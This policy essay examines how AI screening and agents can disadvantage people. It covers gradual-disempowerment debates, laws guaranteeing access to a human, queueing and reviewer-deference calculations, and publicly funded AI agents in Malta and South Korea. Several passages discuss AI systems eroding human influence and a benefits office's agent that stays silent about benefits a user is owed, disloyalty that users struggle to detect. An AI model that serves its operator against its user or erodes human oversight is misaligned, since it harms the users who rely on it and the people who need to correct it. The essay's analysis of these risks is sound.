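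An employer can easily replace a screening model or stop using one, but it is harder to rebuild a staff that knows how to judge applications. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes an argument by Subramanyam Sahoo that delegation lets human abilities wither, which makes later resistance increasingly hard. In the tipping model, many people kept delegating after the original reason had weakened because going back was similarly hard.

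Standards can also outlast the reasons for them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway gauges, the distance between the rails. Early choices were hard to reverse because of sunk costs and the need to coordinate, regardless of which gauge was technically better. But the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War and afterward converged on one. Changes of this size are expensive and may take a political upheaval, but history gives little reason to think they are impossible. It is unclear whether people would keep enough power to force such a change on an economy that no longer needed them.

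### Loyal agents and unequal people

A person with a loyal agent may gain influence. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. Agents could also find grievances that many users share and help them complain or leave together. The restorer, for example, might join two hundred other sellers in contesting a ranking rule that none of them has time to contest alone.

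In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic uses the same possibility to argue against Kulveit and colleagues. The critic argues that if AI does all the work, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and loyal AI can invest it for them. People with money would still decide which books and films sell. Heads of government and of AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and they are few enough to coordinate. The critic therefore expects extreme inequality among people, with *s* close to zero for most groups and *H* still high. The critic guesses that all humans losing power even though AI does what its users want is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

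Several of the original researchers replied in the comments. One asked whom a government's AI would be loyal to, arguing that officials may end up approving whatever it proposes if it is loyal to the institution, and that the country moves toward dictatorship if it is loyal to the president personally. The same researcher also distinguished formal power from real power, noting that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name although he now has little say over them. Another commenter objected that kings lost their power through rebellions and executions, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

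The other main dispute was about property. Owners depend on the state to enforce their rights, so income from capital would make people more dependent on the state. A pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry, while a worker who loses her savings can earn more. Most Americans and Canadians also had no legal way to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The critic's supporters answered that these obstacles would hold back AI systems at least as much, and so would favor the few people allowed to invest.

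The critic has the stronger case on the evidence from hiring and markets. An evaluator that passes over the restorer for a rival with a better assistant moves influence from one person to another. Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger case where agents are only partly loyal and people who refuse to use them lose out to competitors. The critic tried to construct the best version of that scenario and found it more convincing than expected, but still thought people could respond as problems emerged.

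### Resistance and what the scenarios leave out

People may also fight back. In an August 2026 paper, Jedlička criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. He says they leave out how people interpret a new technology, how they organize for or against it, and how much institutions differ between countries. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI in 2023. Workers displaced by AI today are often highly skilled, so they may be better able to organize than the Luddites were. He also expects the European Union, with its stronger labor protections, to follow a different path from the United States or China, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of influence less likely.

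His term "social singularity" refers to a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough. The backlash could come before the breakthrough and even prevent it.

The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure in each system weakens resistance in the others, but they don't estimate how strong that pressure is. Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be either. He accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt, and that the Luddites' direct effect was short-lived.

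Feedback that corrects one problem can leave excluded people worse off. When employers on Freelancer.com began to discount tailored letters, they limited AI users' advantage but also hurt people who had tailored their letters themselves.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions a different part of the argument, the assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough to preserve feedback that corrects institutional mistakes. If they don't, the starting point is wrong, and remedies that build on it may be wrong too. Kulveit and colleagues say only that present institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and offer no measurement.

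### Many small harms and one collapse

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) also describes gradual harm. Discussions of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, usually concern one decisive event, such as a sudden takeover by an AI system. She argues that smaller risks, usually classified as ethical or social, could accumulate until they cross a critical threshold. In her scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and rights violations together wear down a society's resilience until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario, by contrast, the economy may keep growing while people lose their influence over it.

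Suppose a society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapse each year, and each of ten small harms raises that chance by 35 percent. The chance becomes about 20 in 1,000 if the increases multiply, but only 4.5 in 1,000 if they add. As with hiring stages, the conclusion depends heavily on whether the effects multiply, and nobody has measured whether they do for whole societies. An AI-favoring preference could be one of the ten harms, through lost income or lost trust in employers and banks, but its contribution would be hard to isolate.

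### Attempts to measure the loss

The study of Claude conversations measures what happens to individuals in single exchanges. For whole systems, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of laws. They leave open how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, and suggests that long-running studies might then detect it early.

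Data on labor's share of GDP are already available, but they can't settle the disagreement over loyal agents, because that share would fall whether AI systems or a few human owners came to control more of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share separately from those of labor and capital. To do that, statisticians would have to decide when an AI system, rather than its owner, controls the money.

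## Guaranteed access to a human

If the café chain closes its telephone desk, the furniture restorer can deal with it only through software. A law could require the chain to keep a human channel open, but how much that helped her would depend on who answered. If she asks a museum to reconsider a rejection by its screening model, for example, the person she reaches needs the authority to reverse the rejection and must judge her application without relying on the same model. She also needs to reach that person before the museum fills the post and without paying extra, since a fee for human attention would be another gate tax.

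### How much a channel can recover

Let *p* be the share of applicants whom the model passes, *a* the share of rejected applicants who ask for a person, *t* the share of those who get through in time, and *v* the share of their cases that the person reverses. Then

pass rate with a human channel = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *a* × *t* × *v*

Because *a*, *t* and *v* multiply, the channel has almost no effect if any of them is close to zero. Suppose the model passes 40 percent of assisted applicants and 30 percent of equally able unassisted ones, half of those rejected ask for a person, and 80 percent of those who ask reach one in time.

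| What the reviewer does | Assisted applicants who pass | Unassisted applicants who pass | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human channel | 40.0% | 30.0% | 0.75 |
| Reverses 5% of cases in both groups | 41.2% | 31.4% | 0.76 |
| Reverses 30% of cases in both groups | 47.2% | 38.4% | 0.81 |
| Reverses 20% of assisted and 30% of unassisted cases | 44.8% | 38.4% | 0.86 |

A good reviewer should reverse more of the unassisted rejections, because the model turned away a greater number of able people in that group. But to close the gap in the last row, the reviewer would have to reverse 53 percent of those rejections. Human review can therefore reduce the penalty for plain prose, but it is a poor substitute for fixing the model.

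### The right to speak to a person

Most of the new guarantees concern customer service.

| Law or proposal | What companies must do | Who is covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Make a good-faith effort to connect a customer within 15 minutes, or set an appointment within one business day | Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Signed September 28; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
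| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Let customers ask for a person at any point, and answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average | Basic services, such as water, energy and banking, and large companies | In force; companies have until December 28 to adapt |
| Brazil, Decree 13.135 | Have people available from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. every day | Federally regulated services and digital financial services | Published October 9; now in force |
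| United States, Keep Call Centers in America Act | Disclose the use of AI and transfer customers on request to a person in the United States | Businesses that serve consumers | In a Senate committee as of June |
| New York City, consumer rule | Offer an easy way to reach a person | Businesses of any size, as proposed | Proposed October 20 |

The European Union has similar plans. In *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, Wilson (2026) reported in July that shoppers there would soon be able to ask to talk to a person.

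These laws differ most in what the person who answers can do. California's defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides service or support, but nothing in the enacted text gives that person the power to change a decision (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). In Spain, a dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor during the same call, according to El Cronista's *Por disposición de la Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención*. Brazil comes closest to guaranteeing that the person has authority. Companies there may use AI to sort and resolve requests, but they must also provide a person to resolve them, according to KLA Advogados' *Decreto do SAC exige atendimento 24h e humano ao consumidor* (2026). The law firm gives October 29 as the starting date, while Exame's *Novas regras do SAC* (2026) gives November 2.

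The price of a call gets less attention. Brazil's service lines must be free. Spanish companies may not charge more than the cost of a standard call or divert callers from a free number to a paid one, according to CAEB's *Monlex informa sobre Ley 10/2025 de atención al cliente* (2026). California's law doesn't regulate call prices and excludes services that offer a free option.

All these laws protect people as customers. The restorer could use them to dispute a bill from a large electricity company, but not to ask the museum why it rejected her or the café chain why it chose her rival. California's law also exempts telephone lines that companies keep only for dealing with other businesses. She might use the law against a large marketplace that charges her to list her chairs, because she would be a paying customer.

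Customers have reason to want a person. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* (2026) reports that New York City's consumer agency cited older research by the consulting firm Gartner, in which chatbots resolved 58 percent of returns or cancellations but only 17 percent of billing disputes. If a company offers no other channel, customers with the other 83 percent of billing disputes have nowhere else to take them.

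*Customer service chatbots* (2026), by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warned that endless automated loops are especially harmful to people who need help with legal rights, disputed debts or healthcare. The enacted law nevertheless exempts credit bureaus, and hospitals when they communicate about care or bills. An error in a credit record can follow a person from one lender to the next, so the law omits a case where disadvantage is likely to compound.

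Public offices raise a related problem because citizens usually can't go elsewhere. A 2015 Spanish law, quoted in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), lets individuals choose at any time whether to deal with the authorities electronically, unless another rule requires them to. A Catalan law in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025) also bars offices from ever making appointments compulsory. This protects people who can't use a booking site and people who lose every free slot to faster bots.

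Some places protect offline life more broadly. Voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to digital integrity to their constitution in 2023, including a right to an offline life, and Neuchâtel followed in 2024. New York City has required most shops to accept cash since 2020. That rule lets the restorer pay without an app or a bank's approval, but it doesn't help her get hired.

### The right to a human decision

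Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It does not cover conversations. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

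Because of the word "solely," employers can avoid the rule by having an employee approve the model's list. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it.

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include hiring tools. People must be able to oversee these systems and override their output, and someone affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. But the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

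California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire employees. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use an output that this person finds inaccurate or can't corroborate. The employee must also get a written notice naming a human contact. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation and takes effect on July 1, 2027.

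The law would not help the restorer with the museum, since it doesn't cover applicants. An earlier bill would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, but the governor vetoed it in 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that, even for employees, the law leaves "primarily relies" undefined, so courts will probably have to settle its meaning.

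### Queues

A human channel can also fail because it has too few staff. Suppose one person answers a telephone line, calls arrive at random, and they vary in length around an average of six minutes, so the line can handle 10 calls an hour. The average time from dialing to finishing is then

1 / (10 − arrivals per hour) hours

| Calls per hour | Average time, including the call | Callers who wait more than 15 minutes for an answer |
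|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 14% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 49% |
| 9 | 1 hour | 70% |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 84% |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 97% |

Raising arrivals from 9 to 9.5 an hour, an increase of less than 6 percent, doubles the average time from one hour to two. A company can therefore leave its human channel slightly understaffed to discourage people from using it, without closing it.

Customers' AI agents could have the same effect. If they add one call an hour to the original nine, calls arrive as fast as the line can handle them and the queue grows without limit. The company could ask callers to identify themselves and allow each customer one open request. But Brazil bars companies from requiring customers to provide data before connecting them to a person. This rule protects people who struggle with forms, but it also makes it harder to keep agents out.

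Answering faster is much cheaper for large companies. The table applies standard queueing formulas to Spain's three-minute limit and assumes a wage of $25 an hour.

| Calls per hour | Staff | Calls answered within three minutes | Wages per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 14% | $2.78 |
| 9 | 3 | 98% | $8.33 |
| 90 | 10 | 59% | $2.78 |
| 90 | 13 | 98% | $3.61 |

The small company has to triple its staff to meet the 95 percent standard, while the large one needs only 30 percent more, because when many people answer the same line, somebody is usually about to finish a call. This supports the complaint from Brazilian business groups, reported by Exame, that the new rules don't adjust for company size, and California's decision to cover only very large companies.

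California's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), raised a different objection to the state's limits, arguing that fixed time limits would make agents rush, causing errors and stress and putting customers' data at risk. Rushing could defeat the purpose of the limit. Suppose the single agent in the first table shortens calls from six minutes to five, but some callers have to call again because their problem wasn't solved. With nine new problems an hour, the average time per call, including the wait, rises above the original hour once more than about 18 percent of calls lead to another. At 20 percent, it is an hour and 20 minutes.

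The legislature partly addressed such objections. An earlier version of the bill required a connection within five minutes and capped total hold time at ten, limits that Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called too rigid. The final law allows 15 minutes for a connection, caps total hold time at an hour and requires only a good-faith effort to meet these limits. According to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*, companies can satisfy this requirement by adopting commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law directly, so a company that keeps missing the limits may face few consequences.

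### Reviewers who agree with the model

A restorer who gets through quickly may still reach someone who repeats the model's answer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect of them, and argued that the policies can then make faulty systems look legitimate.

Reviewers have reasons to agree with the model. A museum employee who reverses a rejection may have to defend that decision if the new hire does badly, but nobody will ask about an applicant whom both the model and the employee rejected. A reviewer with 60 rejections to check in an hour has one minute for each, which leaves time for little more than reading the model's summary.

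California's rules for dismissals allow the person who corroborates a decision to use personnel files or witness interviews, or to rely only on the data behind the system's output. If a scheduling program wrongly recorded an employee as absent, a manager who checks only that attendance data will find the same absence.

Customer service software can have a similar effect. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), when Salesforce's AI agent hands over a customer, the employee opens the same console the AI used. The customer may not have to repeat everything, but the employee starts with the AI's record of the problem.

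The problem is worse if employees ask the same model what to do. If reviewers judge independently and each has a 30 percent chance of reversing a wrong rejection, an applicant who can appeal to three of them has a 66 percent chance of success. If all three follow one model, her chance stays at 30 percent however often she appeals. Parasurama and Ipeirotis found that similar judgments weakened equal shortlists in the same way.

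An employer could test whether reviewers defer to the model's score by hiding it from them in a random sample of cases. If reviewers reverse 30 percent of rejections without the score and 5 percent with it, they are probably deferring to it. Reviewers could also record their own judgment before seeing the score. This adds little work, but they would still need time to form a judgment.

### Cost and privilege

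Companies replace people with chatbots largely to save money. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), by staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee, says of chatbots that "everybody hates them" but acknowledges that a company saves money by using one instead of hiring a person. Still, the cost of a human channel looks modest for companies as large as those that California covers. If relief staff helped keep all 13 positions in the staffing example filled for 50 hours a week, the desk would cost about $845,000 a year in wages and handle about 234,000 calls. That is less than 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

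Poorly designed rules could still reduce human contact. The Federal Communications Commission voted in 2026 to seek comment on limiting overseas call centers run by communications providers. In Smart Customer Service's *FCC Advances Contact Center Onshoring Initiative*, the head of Sanas, a company that sells speech AI, predicted that the added cost would push many companies toward automation. He has an interest in the outcome, but the incentive he describes is plausible. Rules that raise the cost of human agents need to come with a right to reach a human agent.

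Without such a right, human attention may go mainly to people with money or status. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque uses the title phrase to mean the unearned ability to bypass AI and be treated personally by people. One of her examples is child welfare software that flags poor families who seek publicly funded mental health care, but not families who pay private therapists for the same conditions. She also cites wealthy litigants who hire human lawyers while poorer ones use legal software, and prominent social media users whose posts get human review.

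Lévesque adds that being outside a system is a disadvantage when the system is useful and an advantage when it is harmful, so what matters is whether people can choose. A restorer who can afford AI help but prefers to write her own letters, and can phone a curator, is exercising a privilege. If she can't afford the help and no curator will take her call, she has no choice. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Mind One's Own* (2026), Lévesque extends the argument to work, where elites can resist handing their thinking to AI but entry-level workers can't, which harms the workers' professional growth.

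A guaranteed human channel can turn this privilege into a right, unless the company sells faster access to it. On the line that handles 10 calls an hour and receives 9, callers wait 54 minutes on average. If half of them pay to go first, those callers wait about 10 minutes and the others wait about 98. The average wait is still 54 minutes because the company has hired nobody.

Even on a free line with a single queue, waiting burdens some people more than others. The restorer loses an hour's work for each hour on hold if she has to stay by the telephone, while a richer customer can have an assistant, human or AI, hold for him. California's option of an appointment within one business day would help her, as long as the person who calls back can decide her case.

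## Publicly provided AI agents

A government could give the furniture restorer an AI agent that deals with institutions for her, instead of guaranteeing her a person to talk to. She would then get the kind of help her rival pays for without paying the gate tax. Several governments started giving out AI tools in 2026, mostly chatbot subscriptions, and South Korea plans to add agents that can apply, book and pay on a person's behalf.

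### Who would supply the agent

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines personal agents that bargain with one another over things like traffic, noise and new buildings. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Because some people couldn't afford such agents, he suggests that governments or charities provide "baseline agent services", much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. He also proposes vouchers that people could spend with a provider of their choice, and a basic allocation of computing power that they could use for any purpose.

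The difference between targeted vouchers and a general allocation matters to the restorer. Krier would target vouchers at activities such as healthcare choices, educational planning and democratic decisions, and would not subsidize disputes over garage parking. Letters to museums and listings for chairs don't fit clearly into either group, so targeted vouchers might leave her paying the gate tax, while a general allocation would cover both activities.

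In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier (2026) proposes a "Token Floor" for the United States. The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk, and every American could use a monthly share of them on any certified model. The money would come from a charge on the revenue of large AI developers or from the existing fund that supports broadband access.

A law could instead require every AI company to offer a free agent of a set quality, as some countries require banks to offer basic accounts. This would cost the state little, but companies would have a reason to make the free agent no better than the law required.

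A state could also run its own agent on a model that it built or downloaded. Sharp and colleagues point out that anyone who relies on a company's hosted model may have little control over updates. Downloading a model avoids that problem, but the state then needs its own computing power and engineers. Libraries, unions and legal-aid bodies could avoid this work by choosing a provider and helping people use its agent. They would also be more independent than a government office when a user has a dispute with the government.

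### Programs in 2026

| Country | What people get | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Malta | One year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal | Residents aged 14 and over, and citizens abroad, after a short AI course |
| Malaysia | Three months of selected AI tools | 100,000 people aged 18 to 30 after AI courses, and another 100,000 in 2027 |
| United Arab Emirates | One year of Google AI Plus | University students aged 18 and over |
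| South Korea | Unlimited use of chatbots and agents | All citizens |

The Malaysian terms come from Lowyat.NET's *Budget 2027*, and the Emirati terms come from Khaleej Times' *UAE announces free Google Gemini subscription plan for university students* (2026). Other schemes are even narrower. According to Il Giornale's *Malta regala l’intelligenza artificiale a tutti*, OpenAI's agreement with Greece covers secondary schools and startups and its agreement with Estonia covers students, while Anthropic gives teachers in Iceland free access to Claude.

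Malta's scheme began in May under a partnership that OpenAI (2026) described as the first of its kind. In its first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people started the course and 15,839 finished it and received a subscription, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that about 50,000 people had applied and 32,000 had finished by early November. Those who finished make up roughly 6 percent of the population. The government refuses to publish its contract with OpenAI, so the public can't see what each subscription costs.

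These figures count enrollments and don't measure whether graduates got more jobs, refunds or customers than they otherwise would have. If more Malaysians finish the courses than there are subscriptions, the government could hand out the subscriptions by lottery, and researchers could compare graduates who got one with those who didn't.

South Korea's program, "AI for All", is much larger. It will run through 2030 (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*). Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, built the services, and Korean models must power at least half of what the groups offer. The services are due to launch on December 15 (The Korea Times, 2026, *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15*). People will be able to use them through phone calls, text messages and the country's main messaging app, which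 should help those who would never sign up for a chatbot.

The Korean agents are also meant to work out which benefits a person is entitled to, alert that person and fill in the applications, according to 24 Kanal's *Південна Корея зробить штучний інтелект безкоштовним для всіх 52 мільйонів громадян*. From 2027 the government wants to develop the agents into a personal assistant for every resident.

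Public backing may also help these agents use websites that block automated visitors. Some Korean service providers restrict AI agents because of worries about identity checks, personal data and responsibility for mistakes, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026). But the national railway has agreed to let the three services book its trains, according to Segye Ilbo's *대국민 AI 서비스 명칭 ‘모두의 AI’로 통합*. A private agent without such an agreement might do less for its user even if its model were better.

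### What it costs

ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month in the United States in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). At that price, a government would pay $240 million a year to give it to a million residents. If 6 percent of them signed up, as in Malta so far, it would pay about $14 million a year.

Haqqin.az's *Мальта первой в мире сделала ChatGPT Plus бесплатным для всех граждан* puts Malta's budget at €7 million, which would buy roughly 35,000 subscriptions at the American price. That is only slightly more than the number of people who had finished the course by November. Malta may have negotiated a discount, in which case the budget would cover more subscriptions.

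South Korea plans to spend 250 billion won (about $184 million) on its program in 2027, or about $3.50 per resident, according to The Korea Times' *Korean firms to unveil AI service developed under gov't project* (2026). If the services reach the companies' target of 5 million monthly users, the public cost will be about $37 per user per year. The full cost is higher because the companies pay part of it themselves.

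The Korean budget includes about 2,000 specialized AI chips. Shared among 5 million users, they would give each person about 35 seconds of one chip's time per day. A chip can serve many people at once, so this may be plenty for answering questions and writing letters. Agents that work for hours need far more, and a service without usage limits could become slow if many people ran them.

Frazier does not say how many tokens each American would get. An allocation worth $20 a month for about 340 million people would cost around $80 billion a year, so a guaranteed national minimum would probably have to be worth much less than a commercial subscription.

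### Basic agents against better ones

A free AI agent is most useful when it only has to meet a fixed standard, as with a benefit form. Sharp and colleagues expect that "public-good agents" could reduce such paperwork, which burdens people with low incomes most. AI help also improved people's chances of relief in consumer complaints, which suggests that basic help can be worth a lot in such cases.

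Contests are different because the restorer's chances depend on what help her rivals have. Suppose ten equally good restorers apply for one commission, and an AI judge follows Luce's choice rule. Four applicants pay for premium agents, whose letters have a weight of 2. The other six write their own letters, which have a weight of 1, until the government offers them a free agent whose letters have a weight of 1.5.

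| Situation | Each premium user's chance | Each public-agent user's chance | Chance without an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public agent | 14.3% | – | 7.1% |
| All six accept the public agent | 11.8% | 8.8% | – |
| Five accept and one refuses | 12.1% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| All six accept, and premium letters improve to a weight of 3 | 14.3% | 7.1% | – |

The public agent raises the selection ratio between the two groups from 0.50 to 0.75, still below the four-fifths threshold. If the restorer is the one who refuses the agent, her chance falls from 7.1 to 6.1 percent, because five people she used to match now have an advantage over her. In the last row, the premium users buy something better and everyone's chances return to their starting values, but the public is now paying for six agents.

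Krier expects falling prices to narrow such gaps and observes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But phones, unlike the negotiating agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, don't compete with one another.

A public agent's lag behind the best commercial ones therefore matters more in some uses than in others. Suppose the public agent uses freely downloadable models and is four months behind. The restorer waits four months longer for an agent that can handle a benefit form, and after that the lag hardly matters. In a contest, the lag is a permanent disadvantage. If the best agents' weight grows by 5 percent a month, an agent four months behind wins 45 percent of the time against a single rival using the best agent, and an agent a year behind wins 36 percent.

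South Korea's science minister says the new services have reached more than 90 percent of the performance of paid foreign ones. *O țară pregătește un AI național gratuit* notes that the available information includes no independent tests of this claim. Even if it is true, its significance depends on what the test measured. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right will finish a 20-step task without error 82 percent of the time. One that gets 89 percent right, or nine-tenths as many, will do so about 10 percent of the time.

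A public agent and a human channel help different people. The restorer who wants nothing to do with AI can use a human channel, but a public agent gives her no help and may put her further behind. A human channel mostly helps after something has gone wrong, and each case takes staff time. An agent can write a better letter before the decision, at little extra cost per letter, but it leaves the biased evaluator in place and supplies the kind of text the evaluator favors. The two can also interfere with each other. SK Telecom's agent will make telephone calls for its users, and a small increase in calls can overwhelm a thinly staffed line. They could work well together if the agent collected the documents and a person with authority made the decision.

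### Whose side the agent is on

An agent run by a benefits office has a conflict of interest. If the restorer hasn't claimed $1,200 a year that she is entitled to, the office saves that money for as long as its agent fails to mention it. This could happen without an official ordering it, because the office might be slow to fix errors that save it money.

One answer is a legal duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client, requiring the agent's operator to act in the user's interest and avoid conflicts of interest. Krier's comparison with public defenders is useful because the state pays them to argue against it. For a public agent, the duty could forbid the operator from considering the government's costs when advising a user, and entitle the user to compensation if it did. An auditor could check compliance by giving the public agent and an independent agent the same few hundred invented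 households and comparing the benefits each finds.

Krier describes an agent's loyalties as nested layers, in which the agent serves its user within the provider's rules, and those rules stay within the law. He relies mainly on competition to keep providers loyal, because users would abandon agents that served them badly. This assumes that users can tell when they are served badly, but people in *Project Deal* mostly didn't notice when a weaker model represented them, and a disloyal agent could be just as hard to detect. Certified providers could publish results from standard tests so that people could compare agents.

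Agents that are loyal to their individual users can also hurt users as a group if every agent applies for every job. A limit on applications would help, but only if it covered everybody, because limiting only the public agent would put its users at a disadvantage against people with private ones.

### One provider or several

Giving everyone the same agent would create an algorithmic monoculture on the applicants' side. If the agent misread a housing rule that affected 30,000 people, all of them would get the same bad advice, although the government could correct the error for everyone at once. With several providers, people could get a second opinion, which would help as long as the models didn't share the mistake. Having several models would also protect users if evaluators favored text from their own model.

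Frazier rejects proposals to give every citizen a share of a single company's computing power, because that company would gain too much control. His tokens would work with any certified provider. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has similarly proposed vouchers that would let citizens choose their AI service, according to Realitatea's *Coreea de Sud oferă inteligență artificială gratuită populației*. Letting people choose a provider also addresses part of the objection about loyalty, since the restorer could use a union's agent to challenge a government decision.

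When several providers are involved, it is harder to know who is responsible for a mistake. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI testing company, asks in TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* whether the government or the company would answer for a public agent that caused harm. The problem is serious when the agent deals with benefits, because people may mistake its answer for an official decision. If it wrongly tells the restorer that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply. A government could reduce the harm by treating her claim as filed on the day she first asked.

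### Privacy and dependence

An agent needs to know about the restorer's income, health and family to find every benefit she can claim, and a government-run agent could pass this information to the tax office. Malaysia plans a national cloud to keep citizens' data under the country's control, which would limit foreign companies' access but not the government's. Krier suggests cryptographic methods that prove a fact, such as that a person's income is below a threshold, without revealing the data behind it. A ban on using conversations for enforcement would be simpler, but users would have to trust the government to obey it.

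Lee has also proposed a "data dividend" that would pay people for the data they create by using AI. The ministry is still considering it. Such payments would matter most to poorer users, who might therefore give up more of their privacy than richer ones.

Publicly funded agents could make people less dependent on foreign companies but more dependent on government funding. The ministry says 21 million of the 23 million Koreans who have used generative AI rely on free versions, and the government worries that foreign companies could restrict these or raise prices. A public service protects users from that, but a later government could cut its budget. Segye Ilbo reports that before the launch, cabinet members discussed charging for the service, although the minister said it would stay free.

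Malta's offer carries a more immediate risk because it lasts only one year. If half of the 32,000 graduates came to depend on ChatGPT and paid $20 a month to keep it, they would spend about $3.8 million a year in total, some of it only to avoid falling behind again.
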